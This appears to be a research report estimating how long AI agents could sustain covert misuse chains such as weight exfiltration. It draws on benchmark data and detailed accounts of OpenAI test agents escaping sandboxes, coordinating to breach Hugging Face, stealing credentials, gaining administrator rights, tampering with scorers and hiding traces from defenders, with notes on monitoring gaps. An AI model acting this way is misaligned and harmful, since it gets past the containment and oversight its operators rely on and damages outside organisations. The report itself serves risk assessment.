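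If the horizon for infrastructure operations is a tenth of the software figure, or 2.7 hours, and the steepness is 1, the agent's chance of completing the 42-hour chain falls from 39% to 6%, and its chance of completing a 10-hour chain falls from 73% to 21%. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, however, the operations horizon will reach the present software level in about a year, or in about two years if it starts at a hundredth of that level.

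A tenfold gap for a whole misuse chain seems too large, because much of the chain is hacking and writing small programs, which METR's tasks already include. METR also describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. An operations engineer does similar work when a service fails, so some of the skill should transfer.

METR also studied messiness, meaning the ways in which real work is less tidy than a test. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later compared algorithmic scoring, in which a program applies fixed tests, with holistic scoring, which is based on whether the work as a whole is good enough. Agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring.

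A March 2026 METR study examined code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The changes had all passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

How much this matters for misuse depends on the stage. A program can copy a file even if a maintainer would object that its code is hard to read or maintain. But if the chain requires a change that a colleague will review, poor work could end it, because the colleague might reject the change or find it odd enough to ask questions. If half of an agent's otherwise successful attempts at the 42-hour chain failed this way, its chance of success would fall from 39% to about 20%.

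Agents are weaker still at work that depends mainly on judgement. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Neither task has much in common with running a server, but both are relevant to the points in a chain where the agent has no instruction or error message to go on, such as when it must decide whether to abandon a route that has become too risky.

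### Joining single steps together

An agent can do each step of an operation well and still fail to complete it. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, describes a hacking benchmark in a draft titled *CyScenarioBench*. The draft reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between courses of action or repair the effects of their own mistakes.

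The benchmark tests this at three levels. A task-level test covers a single skill. A path-level test covers a sequence of dependent steps, so the agent has to plan and remember what it has already done. A campaign-level test simulates a whole operation with several possible routes, some of which don't reach the goal. Irregular takes the decisions and constraints from real incidents but builds new environments around them, and keeps these private so that models can't have seen the answers in training.

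Irregular's environments include simulated employees and defensive tools that respond to what the agent does, which makes them more like a real company than AISI's networks. But Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce a live system's complexity or the people who defend it, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long operation are coarse.

The failures it records are familiar from operations work. An agent may lose track of the system's current state, continue with a plan that an earlier step has made impossible, or try an action that the system doesn't allow. These mistakes do little harm in a short test, but in a long chain of steps, an agent that misremembers which account it is using may waste hours and leave a trail of failed requests.

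A model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks suggest, so tests of single tasks overestimate the risk when these failures occur. Irregular argues the opposite, that such tests underestimate the risk because they hide the failures. They would underestimate it only where a model is better at planning and recovering from errors than its scores indicate.

Irregular gives no success rates, so the size of the gap is unknown, but it has probably narrowed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed AISI's 32-step network in some of their attempts, which required keeping a long sequence of steps in order. The strongest models now seem able to join steps together, though not reliably.

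### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence about operations comes from the AI companies' own staff, who use agents on live research systems every day. OpenAI's overall success rates for October 2026 gave a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in the earlier calculation. OpenAI also divided its results by type of work, and highlights those for training runs and for the code behind inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds those for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments.

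| Type of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of these categories are broad and may overlap with narrower ones, but agents did much better at monitoring a live system and answering questions about it than at building or starting one. The first stage of a misuse chain, learning the environment, is mostly reading, so it resembles the work at the top of the table. Later stages require the agent to act on the system, which is closer to launching a run.

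The length of the tasks could explain some of the difference. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's overall results, a success rate of 79% corresponds to tasks of about 18 minutes, 35% to tasks of 5.7 hours and 25% to tasks of nearly 12 hours. Launching a training run probably takes more work than checking on one, but it would have to take almost 20 times as long to explain the whole difference. That seems too much, so agents are probably worse at launching runs than the length of the task alone would predict.

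These rates come from work that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks people hand over. Researchers who expect an agent to fail may do the job themselves, which would make the rates too high for operations work in general. They may also hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

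The scoring is uncertain too. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify outcomes, counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and sorted them by estimated human time. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably better defined than the rest. Any error in the time estimates, such as rating a two-hour task at four hours, would also directly affect the horizon.

OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which may explain why these tasks are so much longer than the 2.2-hour horizon. A person can divide the work, notice a wrong turn and restart it, whereas a covert agent has to work without that help.

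Google's figures are consistent with this but less precise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, concludes that agents have automated some parts of AI research while people remain involved. According to iXBT's account of the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Argon solved only about half of the tasks in one internal test, and people remained essential for designing experiments and diagnosing training problems.

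Diagnosis is an important part of operations, so that last point matters more here than the widely reported figure that 88% of code changes still needed human work. Engineers handed 11.9% of changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, and the 88% is the remainder. It isn't a failure rate, because agents might have been able to write the parts that engineers wrote by hand.

### The dispute over nine and 16 minutes

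In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

The earlier two-point fit to OpenAI's October rates also gave 16 minutes, but the match is partly a coincidence, because that fit left out Naam's upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

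The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's true rates were 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. If they were 44% and 37%, it would be under four minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would stay between 1.6 and 2.6 hours. The two data points therefore support a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, but they can't confirm Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

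Naam's benchmark estimates are also uncertain because they come from the rule of thumb based on general test scores. The 80% horizon calculated earlier from METR's own measurement is 6.75 hours with the steeper curve and 2.5 hours with the flatter one, which is about 25 times and nine times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

One reply to Naam is that METR's times come from newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as specialists. A tenfold difference in human speed would explain the whole gap with the flatter curve, but with the steeper one agents would still do about 2.5 times worse on real work. A smaller difference in speed would leave more of the gap unexplained.

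Impossible requests have a surprisingly large effect on the 80% horizon. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed on exactly 80% of them, and an agent that made even occasional mistakes would have no 80% horizon. Removing impossible requests raises every success rate, but it changes a horizon most when its threshold is close to the highest success rate possible with those requests included.

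If 10% of the requests in each group were impossible, applying this correction to OpenAI's two rates would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 3 hours and the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, the horizons would be 4.1 hours and 44 minutes. Naam concludes that this uncertainty doesn't change the overall picture much. That conclusion is reasonable for gaps of more than thirtyfold, but less so for a ninefold gap that differences in human speed may already explain.

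Not all of Naam's adjustments belong in an estimate for misuse. It makes sense to remove failures caused by ambiguous requests, because an agent that sets its own goal doesn't face them. Failures caused by faulty tools should stay in, because a misuse chain would run on the same imperfect systems as ordinary work. An agent may also choose an impossible goal, such as copying weights when no route exists. The owner needs to count that as a failure, even though no agent could have succeeded.

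Naam is right that companies' records of real work are better evidence about operations than another extrapolation from software tests. The records are evidence that agents succeed less often than METR's horizon implies, especially on short tasks. They don't show that an agent is 30 or 40 times less able to carry out a misuse chain, because most of that ratio could come from differences in the human times and success curve used, and from requests that nobody could complete.

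### Comparing like with like

Suppose a misuse chain would take a newcomer 40 hours and an engineer who already knows the system eight hours. The 40 hours should be compared with a horizon that METR measured against people new to the task, and the eight hours with a horizon measured against a company's own staff. Assuming OpenAI's estimated times describe its own researchers, the table gives the agent's chance of success under each possible comparison.

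| Length of the chain | METR's horizon, 27 newcomer hours | OpenAI data, 2.2 in-house hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 hours for a newcomer | 40% | 13% |
| 8 hours for an engineer who knows the system | 77% | 30% |

The 40% and the 30% come from matching hours and are fairly close. Comparing the engineer's eight hours with METR's horizon gives 77%, which greatly overstates the agent's ability, while comparing the newcomer's 40 hours with the OpenAI horizon gives 13%, which greatly understates it.

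The earlier estimates of 10, 42 and 236 hours assume a newcomer, so they can be compared with METR's horizon. The hours CISA's testers took can be too, because the testers were also new to the networks they attacked. An employee who steals files from a familiar system already knows things a newcomer would have to learn. If the theft took that employee a working day, it could not count as an eight-hour task on METR's scale without adjusting for that knowledge.

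We can apply OpenAI's data to the earlier chains by converting its horizon into newcomer hours. If the fivefold ratio in the example held generally, the 2.2-hour horizon would become about 11 hours. The agent would then have a 52% chance of completing the 10-hour chain, a 29% chance at 42 hours and a 12% chance at 236 hours, compared with 73%, 39% and 10% using METR's horizon. The estimates therefore differ most for the easy chains, where ordinary failures such as a broken tool or a misunderstood setting matter more than the length of the work.

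The ratio will vary by stage. Knowing the system saves an engineer most of the time a newcomer spends finding out where things are, but it may save very little on an unfamiliar technical problem. METR's upper estimate of ten is therefore more plausible for a short task on a complicated system than for a chain of tasks in which one hard problem takes most of the time.

The agent may not be a newcomer either, because it may have notes from earlier work on the same system. If those notes eliminated the 12 hours for learning the environment, the 42-hour chain would shrink to 30 hours, and the agent's chance of success on METR's curve would rise from 39% to 47%. The chance would rise further if the notes also shortened the later stages, so an owner should estimate how long the chain would take a person with the same notes.

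## What agents have done on real infrastructure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. News reports citing anonymous sources soon said that the agents had done in hours what would take a skilled person weeks. This was not a measurement, and it compared hundreds of agents with one person. A measurement from this break-in would be better evidence than test scores and estimates, because the agents were working against a real company's defenders.

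### From exposed credentials to administrator rights

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open access to the internet. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

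Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that perhaps 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the way the task demands. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and some got onto the internet. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked, although Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions.

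The table starts when an agent found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed online. Most of the times come from OpenAI, but the time for administrator rights comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by noze, an IT services company, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time (UTC) | Stage | Hours since the credentials |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares working user credentials with the others | 0 |
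| 11 July, 04:38 | A production server returns internal data, including further credentials | 19 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a production server | 30 |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator rights | 37 |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have control in further parts of the network | 43 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access | 77 |

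### Several clusters in "under 13 hours"

OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters (groups of servers managed as one system) in under 13 hours. The first command ran at 16:07, so 13 hours later was 05:07 the next morning, which fits OpenAI's account of agents acting in further clusters early on 12 July. The agents gained administrator rights at 22:43, 6.6 hours after the first command, according to Hugging Face's timeline, or around midnight, according to OpenAI.

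The companies also describe the extent of the access differently. In its more detailed count, OpenAI lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a highly privileged foothold in another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes movement into "several internal clusters". The stolen credential belonged to a shared account that held administrator rights in several clusters because of a set-up error. The counts probably differ because Hugging Face can include every cluster that the credential opened, whereas OpenAI includes only what its agents demonstrably did.

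Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped related ones into roughly 6,280 "clusters", according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

The length of the attack therefore depends on the starting point. The agents gained administrator rights 6.6 hours after the first command, 37 hours after obtaining the credentials and 95 hours after reaching the internet on 8 July. The 6.6-hour figure is the closest match to a misuse chain by an agent with inside access, because the agents spent the earlier time getting out of their sandbox and into the company. The agents also relied on one misconfigured account, much as CISA's testers relied on credentials that an administrator had left unsecured. Without that mistake, gaining administrator rights might have taken the agents days longer.

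### Hundreds of agents on one job

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, and a few assigned tasks to the others.

The 17,600 recorded actions average only 25 per attacking agent. But many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the recorded actions are a small part of what the agents did. About 44% of the actions fell on 11 July, the day the agents gained administrator rights, compared with 6% the day before. The number of actions measures human work no better than elapsed time does, because an action might be anything from a routine check that a script repeats hundreds of times to the result of hours of analysis.

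Agents that run at the same time can share what they find, which can raise their chance of success much more than extra attempts alone. Suppose a task has three hard stages and a lone agent has a 1% chance of getting through each, so its chance of completing the task is one in a million. If 300 such agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes all three stages is about 0.03%. If they share every result, so that one agent's success opens the next stage to all of them, the group has a 95% chance of getting through each stage and an 86% chance of completing the task.

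The 86% figure is too high because the agents' chances would not really be independent, as with the ten copies considered earlier. But the agents at Hugging Face did build on each other's results. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to one instance of its research model. Wijk and colleagues trace the credentials and the first leak of internal data to one agent, and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to another. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack between the leak and those commands. Even if a single agent took most of the decisive steps, it used credentials and findings that other agents could supply.

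The group could also keep working after failures that would have stopped a lone agent. One agent, urged by another, tried to force its own environment to restart, and its run ended permanently. The others concluded that none of them should try this again. Wijk and colleagues think this kind of cooperation let the group reach milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

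We can't estimate a single agent's time horizon from this attack, because it is only one case and the agents in the group mostly worked on fragments of it. There is also no count of how many agents would have succeeded alone.

The times in the table give a rough upper limit on the sequential work, however many agents there were. If each agent worked five times as fast as a person, the 37 hours from credentials to administrator rights could contain at most 185 hours of sequential human work, and the last 6.6 hours at most 33. The true figures are probably much lower. On 10 July, for example, agents spent part of the time asking for access to private datasets and waiting for replies.

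The agents also had an advantage that METR's newcomers lack. OpenAI had trained the research model during a period when agents already had an unintended message board and internet access, so the model may have learned to look for both. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report that *The Straits Times* carried in September, describes how researchers traced probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May. The researchers found no evidence that it led to a breach. Counting from that date would lengthen the attack to two months of elapsed time but add very little work.

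The agents might have gone much further if they had kept running, so the end of the attack doesn't show their limits either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because something outside their control shut them down. That time fits separate evidence in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which describes two online stores of files that the agents left behind, where the uploads ended at 01:38.

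### Where the comparison with weeks came from

The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026) reprints the 23 July Bloomberg article that made this comparison. People familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously about details not yet public, told Bloomberg that a human would typically need "a couple of weeks" for such an attack. The article gives no method for the estimate, and nobody appears to have timed a person on the same systems.

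The estimate also came before the detailed evidence. Hugging Face published its technical timeline four days later, and OpenAI published its full report in late August. One of Bloomberg's sources said three models were involved, but OpenAI's report names two in the Hugging Face intrusion. By 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had restated the comparison as hours for the models and weeks for a person, which made an informal remark sound more like a finding.

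"A couple of weeks" could mean 80 hours of full-time work by one person, 240 person-hours by a team of three, or two calendar weeks that include a lot of waiting. It is also unclear which part of the attack the sources meant. Two calendar weeks are 26 times as long as the 13 hours of escalation, but three times as long as the 108 hours between the first and last recorded actions.

The estimate is still plausible. CISA's testers took about two weeks to get from a web server to a domain controller at an infrastructure organisation, which is a similar progression. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline thought any capable human team would use the same techniques. Their opinion supports the claim that people could have done the work, but it doesn't show how many hours they would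 have needed.

Even a carefully measured 80 hours would not mean that the agents had an 80-hour horizon, because 700 people attacking Hugging Face together and sharing everything they found would probably also have needed less than two weeks.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals. It locked the agents out on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first internal data leaked, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had detected signs of the attack while it was happening, but the alerts had too low a priority for anyone to connect them in time.

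Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff decided the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 12:06 a.m. the agents were back on the internet.

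OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights at Hugging Face more than a week before an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the intrusion. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them, a detail blogger Simon Willison highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). According to Axios, Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity until after someone had informed the FBI.

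The events of 19 July are in one respect closer to misuse by an inside agent, because the target was the agents' own developer. The first alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. An alert within hours would be quick for a human intrusion, but these agents did a lot between the alert and the response.

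Agents from a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A chain of steps that takes one agent many hours may therefore take a later agent only minutes.

### How much the agents hid

The Next Web describes the attack as loud. The agents had a reason to avoid being locked out, but most of their planning about deception concerned the automatic scorer. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to mislead the scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of which were small, fairly obvious tests.

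Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of their roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that it made errors and that they could have missed subtler falsification.

Other evidence suggests that the agents also made some effort to hide from defenders. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a report by outside researchers at Swarm traces, describes attempts to remove traces. The agents also disguised their traffic well enough that a simple scan of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. But they did not need to stay hidden for months or keep working normally under an engineer's name. The attack therefore provides little evidence about how long it takes to avoid or remove traces, which is the stage of a misuse chain whose length is least certain.

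### A test that began with ordinary access

A two-week exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes much closer to a lone agent misusing its permissions. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff used AI models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had no real users or data, but its defences matched those of the live version. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers should not be able to read.

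One model found a five-step route that nobody at the institute had known about. It let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since closed it.

Finding the route cost less than £150 in model use, which would buy about two hours of a person's time at the $100 an hour that Lyptus offered its security experts. But a person might have needed days just to notice the first of the five steps. AISI did not time anyone on the route, and the two weeks don't show how long a person would take, because they cover three different methods, several models and a lot of checking by engineers.

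The number of steps is also a poor guide to how long the work would take a person. At the average of 26 to 38 minutes a step from AISI's simulated corporate network, five steps would take two or three hours. But that average includes many easy steps, and most of the difficulty here was probably in seeing that five minor weaknesses could combine into a serious one. The project also gives no success rate, so the route can't be placed on a time-horizon curve.

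The test does show that a chain of this kind can be within reach of an agent with ordinary access, even at an organisation that specialises in AI security. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, so with only that system in place the agent would have had almost unlimited retries. A more advanced system detected some of the activity, including repeated attempts to use credentials, and might have ended the attempt early. Nobody knows how the agent would have done if it had tried to evade both systems.

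### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

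These cases add little to an estimate of chain length. Publishing a package in a public repository can involve far fewer obstacles than crossing a company's internal boundaries. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they also don't include the work of staying hidden.

### Ability and restraint in a lone agent

Together, the Hugging Face attack and AISI's test cover most stages of a misuse chain on real or realistic systems. Agents mapped an unfamiliar network, gained broader access rights, found particular files and copied them out. The gap between what agents have done and what misuse would require is largest for weight exfiltration. The largest single file OpenAI describes the agents taking was 731 megabytes, which would take about a minute to copy at 100 megabits per second. The eight terabytes assumed earlier for a leading model's weights is about 11,000 times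 as much.

Individual agents also got stuck. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated a technique that another agent had discovered and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system denied its requests for broader access. The lone agent in AISI's test did get past a similar access restriction. We would expect both outcomes if a single agent's success depends heavily on whether the system's owner has left a mistake for it to find.

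The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the idea that agents hold back only when they cannot succeed. Before the first leak of internal data, about 20% of the agents active on the message board were taking part in the attack. Once an agent confirmed that the method worked, the share rose to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat.

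However, along with the change in ability, the agents were now receiving requests and assignments from one another, and OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. An agent working alone for an engineer would have no group urging it on. The agents on the board were also unrepresentative, because most had reached it while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. The others did not necessarily show restraint, since many may never have found the board or may have had a task they could solve.

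The test also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and the main model was never intended for release. The attack is therefore strong evidence that some agents will misuse access when they see a way to succeed, but weak evidence of how often a released model would.

The transcripts also show one agent holding back because of the odds. It prepared a way to tamper with the scorer, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work. It put the chance that tampering would help at under 5%, and the risk of spoiling its own task at perhaps more than 20%. Other agents, which believed they had already lost any chance of passing, agreed to experiments that were almost certain to fail. Someone who saw only the first agent's final submission would have found no tampering, and no sign that the agent had rejected it because the odds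 were poor.
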